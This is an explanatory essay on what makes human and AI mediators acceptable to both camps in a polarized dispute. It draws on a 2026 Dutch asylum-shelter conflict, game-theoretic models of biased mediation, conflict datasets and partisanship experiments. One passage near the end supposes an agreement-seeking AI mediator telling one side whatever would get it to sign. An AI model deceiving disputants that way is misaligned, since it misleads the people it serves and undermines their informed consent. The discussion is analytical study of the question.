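# What makes an AI mediator acceptable to both sides of a polarized dispute

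## Mediators, acceptance and perceived neutrality

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. The third party has usually been a person, such as a diplomat between two governments or a lawyer between divorcing spouses. In the last few years, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over parts of this work, including drafting compromise texts, toning down angry messages and stepping into arguments. A mediator of either kind is useful only if the disputants are willing to work with it. In a bitter dispute, both sides must be willing at the same time, and it is not obvious what makes them willing.

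The village of Engelen, on the edge of the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch, had a dispute of this kind in 2026. In April the city announced that it would house 50 asylum seekers under 18 in a former police station in the village. Darroch (2026), in *Villagers at centre of asylum row urge council to heal divide*, described what followed. Opponents marched out of concern for women's safety, and some protests turned violent. Supporters spoke of a hate campaign, with swastikas sprayed on their homes. One woman who defended the plan at a council meeting in August said she was on a blacklist. Yet at that meeting, people from both camps asked the mayor to come and talk to the villagers before the final decision.

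The municipality is the natural go-between, but neither camp trusts it much. Opponents complained that the outcome was fixed before they were involved, according to Dagblad010's *Honderd mensen bij inspraakavond over asielopvang Engelen* (2026). Documents requested by the campaign group Veilig Engelen ("Safe Engelen") suggest that the city had known of the plan since October 2024 and published it only after the local elections, the news programme Hart van Nederland reported in *Spoeddebat over asielopvang Engelen, wethouder wist mogelijk al eerder van plannen* (2026). Other villagers said the city had been too slow to act against the threats. The municipality also has a stake in the dispute, because national law obliges it to take in a share of asylum seekers. In *Gemeenteraad hoort voor het laatst inwoners over asielopvang Engelen* (2026), the current-affairs programme EenVandaag asked whether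 a municipality can really listen when it has to take a decision that not everyone supports.

Suppose somebody offers the villagers an AI system, which has no house in Engelen and no seat on the council. Whether both camps would use it, and why, depends on several things that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech.

### Mediators, judges and facilitators

A mediator is a third party who helps disputants reach their own agreement and has no power to impose one. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) describes mediation as help, given with the parties' consent, towards "mutually acceptable agreements". The notes on mediation by UNCITRAL (2021), the UN's commission on international trade law, specify that the mediator helps the parties communicate and cannot force a solution on them.

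Unlike a judge or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties have usually agreed in advance to accept), a mediator cannot impose a decision. This changes what acceptance means, because the loser of a lawsuit has to comply whatever they think of the judge, while a mediator has little to work with except the parties' consent. People also tell a mediator things they would hide from someone who might later rule against them, which is probably why many jurisdictions, according to UNCITRAL, bar a mediator from acting as judge or arbitrator in the same dispute unless the parties agree otherwise.

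By this test the government of 's-Hertogenbosch was not a mediator in Engelen, however well it listened, because its executive had the power to decide on the shelter. The parties on the city council debated the shelter on 16 September but did not vote. They could only pass their opinions to the executive, as the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant reported in *Alle ogen op raad Den Bosch bij debat over asielopvang Engelen* (2026). AI can also be given the power to decide. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy mention an AI arbitration model alongside systems that mediate. Whether people would accept a machine's ruling is a separate question from whether they would let a machine help.

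A facilitator manages a discussion (turns, tone, summaries) without necessarily seeking a settlement. CRInfo's *What is Facilitation?* (2003) says that facilitators lead a process but have no authority to decide anything. The International Association of Facilitators' definition, as EKU (Eastern Kentucky University) gives it, comes from the consultant Roger Schwarz and includes acceptance: a facilitator is someone whose selection "is acceptable to all the members of the group" and who is neutral on the substance. In Engelen, a facilitator would run the evening in the village hall and make sure nobody shouted anyone down. A mediator would also try to find out whether, say, an earlier curfew or a different building could bring the camps to a deal.

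### Acceptance in four steps

Acceptance is a disputant's willingness to start with a mediator, stay, endorse what it produces, and abide by the result. These are separate decisions, and professional rules for human mediators already distinguish several of them. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, give the parties a free choice when they select the mediator, take part or withdraw, and settle on an outcome.

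A party that passes one step may still fail the next. Agreeing to start may require very little, and some people will turn up mainly to avoid looking unreasonable. The United Nations warns mediators that consent does not always turn into full commitment. In a conflict with many actors, some may agree to talks while others refuse. Those who agree may withdraw later, especially if they are divided internally, and a splinter group may then try to derail the process. Veilig Engelen, for example, could agree to mediation and still lose half its members over the first draft.

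A party that stays to the end of a mediation may still reject the text, or endorse it and later break it, as a dispute in another Dutch town showed. An emergency shelter for 250 asylum seekers in Uithuizen was due to close on 1 September 2026, when the agreement between the municipality and the COA, the national agency that houses asylum seekers, ran out. The COA kept it open for another year, saying there was no room elsewhere, and the municipality started legal proceedings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Gemeente en COA in de clinch over openhouden azc Uithuizen* (2026). Nobody had mediated that agreement, so the case is not evidence about mediators. Darroch reported that some residents of Engelen worried about compliance too, asking whether the council and the COA would keep to what they agreed.

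The last step is also where a mediator has the least influence. According to the United Nations, whether a peace agreement lasts depends on the parties' commitment, public support, and a way to handle disagreements that arise as people carry it out. The Singapore Convention, a UN treaty, provides for the enforcement of mediated settlements in international business disputes, but a paragraph that 40 villagers approve on a screen has no such legal backing.

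The steps have to be counted separately because a good score on a late step can hide a bad one on an early step. Suppose a mediator invites 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the shelter:

| | Invited | Start | Stay | Endorse the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 100 | 90 | 80 | 64 |
| Opponents | 100 | 40 | 30 | 24 |

Among the people who stayed to vote, 80% on each side endorsed the text, but they made up only 64% of invited supporters and 24% of invited opponents. The opponents who distrusted the mediator most had probably left before the vote.

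Pooling the two sides' votes causes a similar error. If 75 of 80 opponents and 5 of 20 supporters approve a text, it has 80% approval overall, even though one side rejected it by three to one. Two-sided acceptance means acceptance counted separately on each side.

### What polarization adds

In a polarized dispute, a person's position on the issue also marks which group they belong to, so conceding can look like deserting the group. Darroch reported that one resident of Engelen told the council the shelter had "driven a wedge between friendships". When a dispute has divided people in this way, a mediator needs a text that they can endorse in front of their own side, which is harder to write than one they would endorse in private.

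Distrust also spreads to third parties. Anyone who knows the case well enough to help has probably already done something that one camp resents. In Engelen both camps complained about the municipality, but this is weak evidence that it was neutral. A city could push a shelter through without consulting anyone and also fail to protect the people who support it, in which case both complaints would be right.

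Polarized disputes also mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. One group in Engelen presented night-time noise readings of 83 decibels at the site, 18 above the local limit, which a second set of measurements could confirm or refute. The city wanted equal numbers of girls and boys in the shelter, and data can help people judge how realistic that is, since five out of six underage asylum seekers are male. But data can't settle how much a village owes to strangers or how much weight to give residents' fears. On these questions, even the choice of words favors one side. A mediator may describe the same 50 people as "children" or "young men" in a draft, and each camp will notice which term it picked.

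### The forms an AI mediator takes

The idea of technology as a participant in disputes predates language models. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy credit it to Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, who called technology the "fourth party", which either supports or replaces the human third party. Four forms of this fourth party are now common.

- **Writer of a common statement.** Each participant submits an opinion, and the system drafts a text that the whole group might endorse, often revising it after criticism. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, works this way.
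- **Intervener in a live exchange.** The system follows a conversation as it happens and posts messages of its own when the talk turns hostile or gets stuck.
- **Rewriter of messages.** One person writes something angry, and the system offers a calmer wording before the other person reads it.
- **Sorter of many people's proposals.** The system takes in statements from hundreds or thousands of people and brings forward some of them, for instance those that win approval from people who usually disagree, a method known as bridging.

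One system can play several roles. LLMediator, an experimental platform that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, rewrites inflammatory messages, suggests interventions to a human mediator, and can intervene by itself. A system that only calms the tone is strictly a facilitator, though people often call it a mediator.

When people decide whether to accept an AI mediator depends on its form. Users of a rewriter have to trust it a little with every message, and they can reject its suggestion each time. A group judges a statement writer mainly at the end, when it reads the draft. People using a sorter may never see what it left out, so they may accept its list without having formed any view of the system.

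### Three candidate causes

Suppose both camps in Engelen accept such a system. One possible reason is that it is actually impartial, meaning that its conduct and output favour neither side, judged by a stated standard that does not depend on the disputants' impressions. For human mediators, the Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", which describes a state of mind. It makes more sense to judge a program by what it does, but the choice of standard then matters a good deal. If 70 villagers oppose the shelter and 30 support it, treating the camps equally means giving each half the space in a draft, while treating the villagers equally means giving the opponents 70%, so a draft that meets one standard is biased by the other.

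Perceived neutrality is a disputant's belief that the mediator favours neither side. This belief can be wrong, since people may trust a biased mediator or suspect a fair one. Researchers can ask each side directly or infer the belief from behaviour, and the two methods may give different results. In diplomacy, "neutrality" has a wider meaning. The United Nations distinguishes impartiality from neutrality because its mediators have to uphold certain values while treating the parties fairly. An AI mediator is often in the same position. If its developer has trained it not to write insults about ethnic groups, it is not neutral about such insults, and the rule will more often restrict the side that uses them more.

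Another possible factor is transparency, which means telling disputants that the mediator is an AI, how it works, or what its known biases are. The Model Standards already require human mediators to disclose any tie that could reasonably raise a question about their impartiality, after which they may usually continue if all parties agree. Disclosure could make disputants more willing to accept an AI mediator by showing that there is nothing to hide, but it could also give them a new reason to refuse.

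The remaining candidate, identity cues, has little to do with what the mediator does. Identity cues are information about whether the mediator is an AI or a human, who made it and who its supposed allies are. According to UNCITRAL, an institution that picks a human mediator for an international dispute may consider whether the person should have a different nationality from the parties. For an AI system, the similar cues are the company that built it, the country it comes from and the body that brought it in. A villager might see the same program, producing the same words, quite differently if Veilig Engelen offered it than if the municipality did.

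Outside an experiment, identity cues, transparency and actual impartiality change together. For example, if a city hires a university to run its AI mediator, the university's name is a new identity cue. When the researchers publish the instructions they gave the model, they increase transparency. They also improve actual impartiality, because they take more care to remove any slant from instructions that outsiders will read. If both camps then take part, nobody can tell from the result which change persuaded them. A single act can also change two of these factors, as when telling people "an AI wrote this" both discloses the process and gives them an identity cue.

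Acceptance can also affect impartiality. A camp that trusts the system will write long, careful explanations of its view, while one that distrusts it will write two lines or nothing, so the draft will tend to represent the first camp better. Someone who saw only the biased draft and the second camp's rejection of it might conclude that the bias caused the rejection, even though the distrust came first.

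An experiment can separate the causes of acceptance by changing one and holding the others constant. It could present the same text under two different names, or two texts with different slants under one name. If actual impartiality drives acceptance, developers should work on making their systems' writing balanced. If identity cues drive it, people may not notice that work, and both sides could accept a slanted mediator with a well-chosen sponsor.

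## Theory and records of human mediation: must a mediator be impartial?

Diplomats and political scientists disagreed about whether a mediator must be impartial long before anyone proposed using AI. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina after the 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, wrote that an honest broker "must, above all, be neutral". The scholar Saadia Touval had argued in 1975 that parties will accept biased mediators and that such mediators can succeed. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) quotes both and goes further than Touval. He argues that an impartial mediator will fail at one common task, and that only a mediator who favours the side being addressed can succeed at it.

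### Why people may believe a biased mediator

The mediator's task is to warn one side that the other will fight rather than give in. Each side has a reason to seem more determined than it is, so neither believes what the other says about its resolve. A mediator with better information could prevent a pointless breakdown if the side being warned believes the warning.

Suppose side A is dividing 100 points with an opponent and can demand either 80 or 50. A weak opponent will accept either demand. A tough one will accept only 50, and if A demands 80, the talks collapse and A gets 30. A thinks there is a 30% chance that the opponent is tough. Demanding 50 gets A 50 for certain, while demanding 80 gives it a 70% chance of 80 and a 30% chance of 30, or 65 on average. Without advice, A therefore demands 80, and the talks collapse 30% of the time.

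Now suppose a mediator has studied the opponent and can tell whether it is tough, with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mediator only wants to avoid a collapse, it will say "tough" whatever it has found. This is because even an opponent that looks weak has about a 5% chance of being tough, and a smaller demand from A removes the risk of a collapse. But A can work this out, so it ignores the warning and demands 80 as before.

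A mediator who wants what A wants has no reason to give a false alarm, because A would lose 30 points. The mediator says "tough" only when they believe it. A knows this, so it lowers its demand when it hears the warning.

| Mediator | What it tells A | A's average result | Talks collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 65 | 30% |
| Wants only to avoid a collapse | Always "tough" | 65 | 30% |
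| Shares A's interests | "Tough" when it thinks so | 68.3 | 3% |

The opponent also does better with A's friend as mediator, since a tough opponent now usually gets a deal instead of a collapse. The opponent gains only because A started out too confident. If A had put the chance of a tough opponent at 70%, it would have demanded 50 without any advice, and a weak opponent would have good reason to reject A's friend as mediator.

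The more a mediator fears failure, the more biased toward A it must be for A to believe it. If a collapse would hurt the mediator as much as losing 100 points, it needs to value A's points only about a sixth as much as A does to report a weak opponent honestly. If a collapse would hurt it as much as losing 600, it needs to value them nearly as much as A does. Kydd's model also sets an upper limit on bias, which a mediator exceeds only by being "more royalist than the king", opposing concessions that A itself would want to make.

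Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri replied that they wouldn't. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. The Russians warned him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes that another scholar doubts both that sympathy and the importance of the invasion threat.

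The cases support the theory less than they seem to. Haig's trouble was that a party distrusted him as its enemy's friend, which is unsurprising. The theory's surprising claim is about a mediator who favours nobody, and neither case includes one. The model also has only one party listening to the mediator. Kydd concedes that it may seem to describe an adviser rather than a mediator, and answers that mediators often act as advisers. But one side may refuse to meet a mediator whom the other believes completely, and the model does not cover that decision.

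### Vouching for the other side

The residents of Engelen who doubted that the council and the COA would keep their word were concerned with honesty, not determination. For this kind of problem, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a mediator privately tells each side whether the other is likely to honour a deal or exploit it.

Suppose the mediator gains 10 points if both sides keep a deal, gains nothing if there is no deal, and loses 20 if one side cheats the other. It will vouch for a party only if it thinks the party is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. Without the loss of 20, it would vouch for anybody, since the deal might work out and it would lose nothing if one side cheated. A mediator that would be pleased to see A cheat B will also vouch for A whether or not A is honest, so B cannot rely on it. A trustworthy mediator would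 rather have no deal than see either side cheated, a property Kydd calls exploitation aversion.

This is close to what most people mean by fairness, but it is not indifference. Kydd traces it to a preference for moderate outcomes. A mediator who wants a settlement in the middle will dislike cheating by either side, because cheating makes a lopsided result more likely. Kydd's example is George Mitchell, the former US senator who chaired the Northern Ireland talks and assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd points out that if that were literally true, Mitchell would have been useless for building trust, because someone who only wants the conflict to end will say whatever ends it.

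Reputation can partly replace exploitation aversion. If parties stop hiring a mediator who has vouched for a side that then cheated, even a somewhat biased mediator has a reason to be honest, as long as the bias is not too strong. Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach observed that parties in Central America often preferred mediators from their own community, with known sympathies, to neutral foreigners. Kydd's explanation is that local mediators had a reputation to protect, because they would still be living among the parties after the agreement. By contrast, when President Clinton mediated between Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David in 2000, success would have brought him an enormous reward and he was unlikely to mediate on that scale again, so reputation gave him less reason to be candid.

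Another reply, Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), modelled the original task of warning about an opponent's determination and found that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if it doesn't care which settlement the parties reach, while Rauchhaus calls one impartial if its preferred settlement lies somewhere between the deals under discussion. In the example above, a mediator who would most like A to get 70 points is impartial by Rauchhaus's definition. By Kydd's it is biased towards A, because 80 is closer to 70 than 50 is. Kydd concluded that the two results do not necessarily conflict, and that in both models a mediator who only wants to prevent a war is ineffective.

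### The records of international and civil-war mediation

About 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator, according to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite. That leaves plenty of cases for testing the theory, but the results are mixed.

Rauchhaus tested his argument on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides disputes into phases and rates each third party's bias on a five-point scale. The ratings are based on any economic, political or military aid the third party gave one side, its public statements and, in unclear cases, its past relations with the disputants. Impartial mediators generally did better, and mediation did better than other forms of intervention, including coercion.

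In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, a summary of his own work, Isak Svensson (2013) reports that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about negotiated settlements in internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003. His explanation is that governments fear rebels will misuse the recognition and power they gain from a peace deal, and that this fear is reduced if the rebels accept a mediator who is friendly to the government.

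*Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) examined 124 peace agreements between 1989 and 2004. Agreements from biased mediation more often included power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions on justice, all of which researchers generally consider good for lasting peace. Svensson argues that neutral mediators have an incentive to rush because they are there mainly to end the war, while biased ones take care to protect the side they favour. Mediators close to the rebels tended to produce political power sharing and outside security guarantees, while those close to the government tended to produce territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government side. An amnesty may make it easier to stop fighting, but Svensson acknowledges that it also lets human-rights abusers go free.

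Svensson's classification of mediations makes this result harder to interpret. He counted a mediation as biased if any of its mediators was biased, so some of his "biased" cases also included neutral mediators. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* uses a finer measure, which adds up the biases of all the mediators in an attempt. In civil wars between 1989 and 2005, agreement was more likely when the mediators included friends of both sides. Some of the success Svensson found may therefore have come from each side having a friend among the mediators, rather than from bias towards one side.

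These studies measure bias mainly by a mediator's history, such as whom it armed, financed or publicly backed. In the terms used above for AI mediators, such a history is closer to an identity cue than to a lack of actual impartiality. A state may run the talks fairly or unfairly whatever its past ties, so the records can't show that biased conduct helps. At most, they show that known sympathies need not prevent an agreement and may sometimes help produce one.

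A broader review, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mediation*, covers 138 reports on whether mediation helps prevent mass atrocities and related outcomes such as civilian killings. It lists an unbiased mediator or process and a mediator with strong leverage (the power to reward or punish the parties) among the features most strongly associated with success. A mediator who is both unbiased and powerful may be hard to find, since powerful states usually have interests in the wars they mediate.

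None of this evidence is experimental, and mediators are not assigned to wars at random. The hardest conflicts often attract the most skilled mediators, which can make good mediators look ineffective. A speaker at a meeting of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) compared this to judging a hospital worse than a student health centre because more people die there. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that selection also works against success because the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. His argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, for which he offers qualitative evidence. The economist Rohner, reviewing the research, concludes that it has been difficult to establish a causal effect of any kind of mediation.

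The records also tend to leave out how parties first decide whether to accept a mediator, since they normally begin after one has been accepted. If a rebel group turned down five biased mediators and accepted the sixth, only the sixth would normally appear in the records.

### Why parties accept a mediator with its own interests

In passages that Kydd quotes, Touval and his co-author William Zartman argue that mediators are seldom indifferent to the terms. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, for instance, the US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wanted Egypt to recover the Sinai peninsula because that would help win Egypt over as an ally and reduce Soviet influence. Touval and Zartman also argue that "leverage is the ticket to mediation", meaning that parties accept a powerful outsider because it can obtain concessions that they could not obtain themselves.

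A mediator's closeness to one side can even attract the other, because the mediator may be able to "deliver" its friend, meaning persuade or pressure it to concede. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a challenger did worse if it was allied with the mediator, as one would expect if mediators restrain their own allies. Kydd adds that many of these mediators were great powers, which could have used threats and rewards instead of persuasion. Svensson makes a similar point about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He says most informed observers think peace there is impossible unless the United States acts as broker. In his account, Sweden's main contribution in the late 1980s was to mediate between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which turned Israel's main supporter into a peacemaker.

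In the theoretical model of *Biased Mediation*, parties who know little about each other's position accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too strong. Commercial disputes may follow a similar pattern. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Biased Is Better and Impartiality Is In* (2012) describes an article by the mediation scholar Christopher Honeyman and two colleagues. Honeyman had noticed that more and more parties, especially in the biggest disputes, were choosing mediators without classical training. The article's title suggests that these parties wanted "connectedness and authority" instead.

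### What practising mediators say earns trust

Professional mediators tend to give impartiality more weight. For *Building Trust in Peace Mediation*, Gehrig, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) reviewed research and held interviews and group discussions with practitioners, and they call impartiality "crucial" for trust in a mediator. They use the term to include not taking sides, making each party feel heard, keeping their secrets, explaining clearly what the process can and cannot produce, and knowing which local words will cause offence.

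Different qualities seem to matter at different stages of acceptance. Someone a party already trusts can help start talks by vouching for the mediator. One senior mediator told Gehrig and colleagues that connections can secure a first meeting, but a second depends on showing empathy, respect and understanding. Later, a mediator can lose trust by pushing its own solution, setting deadlines that suit its own schedule, or wanting an agreement "at all costs". This last complaint fits Kydd's models well, because parties have little reason to believe a mediator who would say anything for a deal.

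The practitioners' view and Svensson's findings conflict less than they seem to, because practitioners are talking mainly about how a mediator behaves during mediation, while Svensson measured whom the mediator had supported before mediation began. Still, interviews like these are limited evidence of what disputants want, because mediators see themselves as impartial professionals and hear less from the parties who never agreed to meet them.

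Some people in the profession have also come to doubt the ideal itself. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025) calls neutrality hard to define, hard to achieve and of questionable value. It cites the scholars Astor and Mayer on the lack of a complete or universally accepted definition. The practical difficulty is clearest when one side is much stronger, because treating both sides identically can leave the weaker one at a disadvantage, while helping it catch up looks like favouritism. Svensson describes how Norway helped the Tamil Tigers, the rebel group in Sri Lanka, build up the organisation they needed for peace talks, and how the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as the rebels' friend.

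The same could happen in Engelen. If the municipality brings lawyers and planners while the residents' group brings volunteers, an AI system could offer the volunteers extra help with their arguments. Supporters of the shelter might reasonably call that help biased, but without it, opponents might reasonably say the system favours whoever writes better.

### What carries over to an AI

An AI mediator in Engelen would have no leverage, because it could not pay for a new sports hall or threaten the council with cuts. The reason Touval and Zartman give for accepting a partial mediator would therefore not apply, unless a ministry or another powerful body stood behind the AI. According to Kydd, the political scientist Thomas Princen distinguished weak mediators, who are impartial, from powerful ones with interests of their own. An AI system would belong with the weak ones.

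An AI mediator would also have no evident stake in the outcome, but this is less of an advantage than it seems. Developers may well train or instruct it to find wording that as many people as possible will endorse. It would then resemble the mediator in Kydd's first model, who wants a deal and doesn't mind which. If it told opponents of the shelter that the other camp would never accept a smaller building, they would have reason to suspect it was only trying to get them to sign. If its developers had instead trained it to be honest, even when that made agreement less likely, it would avoid this problem, but the villagers would need some way of knowing it had been trained that way.

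How much credibility matters depends on what the mediator does. Kydd's models cover passing on hidden information but leave out other things mediators do, such as making proposals. A system that drafts a common statement mainly makes proposals. Both sides can read the draft and judge its wording without having to believe the system about anything they can't see. Credibility matters more if the AI carries private messages between the sides or assures one that the other will keep its word.

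A further weakness of an AI system in that role is that it may know little beyond what the parties have told it. Kydd points out that a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff a mediator who will pass the message on. Human mediators can partly make up for this by talking to outsiders, and some states that mediate also have intelligence services. An AI system in a village dispute could read council documents and measure noise levels, but it would have trouble finding out how many protesters would really go to court.

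Software may be better than human mediators at sticking to a fixed rule. Economists who design institutions mathematically often treat the mediator as such a rule, one that turns the parties' private messages into recommendations. Horner, Morelli and Squintani use this approach to compare mediation with arbitration and with talks that have no third party. Kydd objects that such a mediator is "an automaton". To keep the parties honest, the rule must sometimes let talks fail even after the mediator has heard enough to save them, and a human who wants peace would not go through with that. A program could, but both camps would have to believe that nobody can override it. Language models are also a poor example of a fixed rule, since their answers vary and their makers keep updating them.

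If one company's system handles thousands of disputes, the company has a long-term interest in the system's reputation for honesty, much as Kydd's repeatedly hired mediator has in its own. This incentive works only if people find out when the system has misled somebody, and confidentiality makes that difficult. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible partly because the media there are more likely to expose a deception. Letting outsiders inspect an AI mediator's instructions and records could also make deception more likely to be exposed.

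The maker may have a stake in a dispute even if the system has none. A company that sells mediation software to municipalities has a commercial reason to please them, but no similar reason to please protesters. Some people will also have views about the company's politics. If the opponents in Engelen decided that the maker was on the city's side, they might dismiss even an accurate warning from the system, as the Argentine generals dismissed Haig's.

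## Experiments on how disputants judge human third parties

In a laboratory, researchers can vary a mediator's ties and conduct separately, which they cannot do with records of wars and crises. They can tell some students that the mediator has ties to their opponent and others that the mediator has ties to them, then have the mediator recommend the same settlement to everyone. The students have far less to lose than a government or a village, but researchers assign the mediators at random, which removes the selection problem in the field records.

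### A mediator's ties and its conduct

Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991), in *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, gave some participants a mediator who gained when they gained, and others a mediator who gained when they lost. The mediator then recommended a settlement that favoured the participant, favoured the opponent or treated both evenly. Participants distrusted a favourable recommendation from a mediator whose interests were opposed to theirs, and rated that mediator less acceptable. Wittmer and colleagues call this a "Trojan horse effect". If a refugee charity offered to mediate in Engelen and proposed cutting the shelter from 50 places to 20, the shelter's opponents might well distrust the proposal for the same reason.

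A mediator with ties to the other side seems to do better by being even-handed than by being generous. *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, by Carnevale and Choi, describes a 1996 experiment by Carnevale and Sharon Arad in which students negotiated with the help of a mediator, really a computer programme, that recommended outcomes. Students thought the mediators that made even-handed recommendations were the fairest, and what a mediator recommended mattered more than its ties. A mediator they expected to side with the opponent became more acceptable when it made clearly even-handed proposals. But students judged an unfavourable proposal less harshly if they had expected the mediator to be on their side, an effect Carnevale and Choi call "cushioning".

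Some diplomats have behaved as if they knew this. When the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin mediated between India and Pakistan in 1966, his country had closer ties to India than to Pakistan. According to Carnevale and Choi, he tried to keep press coverage of the two countries balanced, and the Soviets alternated which one they named first.

A third party's ties to the opponent can also leave a disputant more satisfied. Conlon and Ross (1993), in *The Effects of Partisan 3rd Parties on Negotiator Behavior and Outcome Perceptions*, ran two experiments in which participants learned before negotiating that the third party was affiliated with their side or with their opponent's. The third party later imposed a settlement. Participants who had expected a hostile third party lowered their hopes and were happier afterwards with both the outcome and the third party. A settlement of 50 points is more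 pleasing to someone who expected 30 than to someone who expected 70. But a third party who imposes a settlement is closer to an arbitrator than a mediator, and many of these participants might have refused to start if they had been free to choose.

In all these experiments, people negotiated disputes the researchers had invented. *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties* (Arad and Carnevale, 1994) used a real one, the conflict over Jerusalem. Pro-Israeli and neutral participants read a proposal that was either pro-Israeli or even-handed, from a source described as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown views. According to *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's research by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, the sources included the president of the American Jewish Congress and the president of the Arab League.

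Neutral participants based their trust on whether the proposal was even-handed, while pro-Israeli participants based theirs on whether it suited them. The pro-Israeli participants trusted the pro-Israeli source whether or not its proposal was fair, and trusted it more than a pro-Palestinian source that made the same even-handed proposal. A mediator's conduct may therefore outweigh its ties mainly for people without a strong prior commitment, since committed partisans seem to judge conduct by whether it helps their side. Arad and Carnevale warn that even-handed behaviour that impresses onlookers is likely to look biased to the disputants. Putnam and colleagues point out that the study had no pro-Arab group, so it covers only one side of the conflict.

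Disputants have good reason to pay attention to a third party's ties to either side, because third parties favoured the disputant from their own group in two studies in *Identity-b(i)ased Intervention of Third Parties* (Loschelder, Bündgens and Trötschel, 2012). *Disputing Neutrality* argues that ordinary mediation techniques, such as summarizing each person's story or helping someone put their case, can also look like favouritism if the mediator uses them unequally. It analyses a filmed small-claims mediation in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias during the hearing.

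### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, after Israeli troops had moved into the west of the city. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. Of these, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. Each partisan group thought the programmes favoured the other side.

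| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data support both. One is that partisans compare a report with what they believe to be true. Suppose an opponent of the Engelen shelter thinks 80% of the good arguments are on her side, and a supporter thinks 80% are on his. A draft that gives each side half the space will seem to both to give their own side 30 percentage points too little, even if they agree on exactly what it contains.

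The other explanation is that partisans disagree about the content itself. The pro-Arab students recalled far more favourable references to Israel from the same tape than the pro-Israeli students did. Each group predicted that neutral viewers would turn against its own side. This was probably not wishful thinking, since partisans would presumably rather believe that outsiders agree with them. When the researchers adjusted for what the students thought they had seen, the two groups still disagreed about whether the tape was fair.

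In both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves best informed saw the most bias against their side. They were also the most emotionally involved, so the two influences are hard to separate, but self-rated knowledge predicted perceived bias better than emotional involvement did. Giving the villagers of Engelen more background before they read a mediator's draft might therefore not stop them from seeing bias in it.

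The effect does not appear everywhere. In a telephone survey of 160 voters shortly before the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found that 66% thought the media had been fair. Those who did see bias almost always thought it was against their own candidate. The team later showed particular articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, who did not generally see them as hostile. The election was over by then, and few of these participants felt strongly about either man. A mediator in a mild dispute may face much less suspicion than one in Engelen.

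The Beirut study also does not establish that the coverage was balanced, because the researchers had no independent measure of fairness. Neutral students gave answers closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, although the better-informed neutrals were about midway between the two sides. The coverage could have leaned somewhat one way and still drawn complaints from both groups. Vallone and colleagues expect even the most impartial mediators to face accusations of bias, for the same reasons. But complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a mediator is neutral, as with the municipality in Engelen.

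### Reactive devaluation

People may also judge a proposal by who made it before they have thought much about its terms. Valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it is called reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When pedestrians were told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

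Some of this caution is reasonable, since an opponent is unlikely to offer a deal they expect to lose from. But later experiments found that negotiators also devalue offers whose terms are clear and offers from people they do not regard as opponents.

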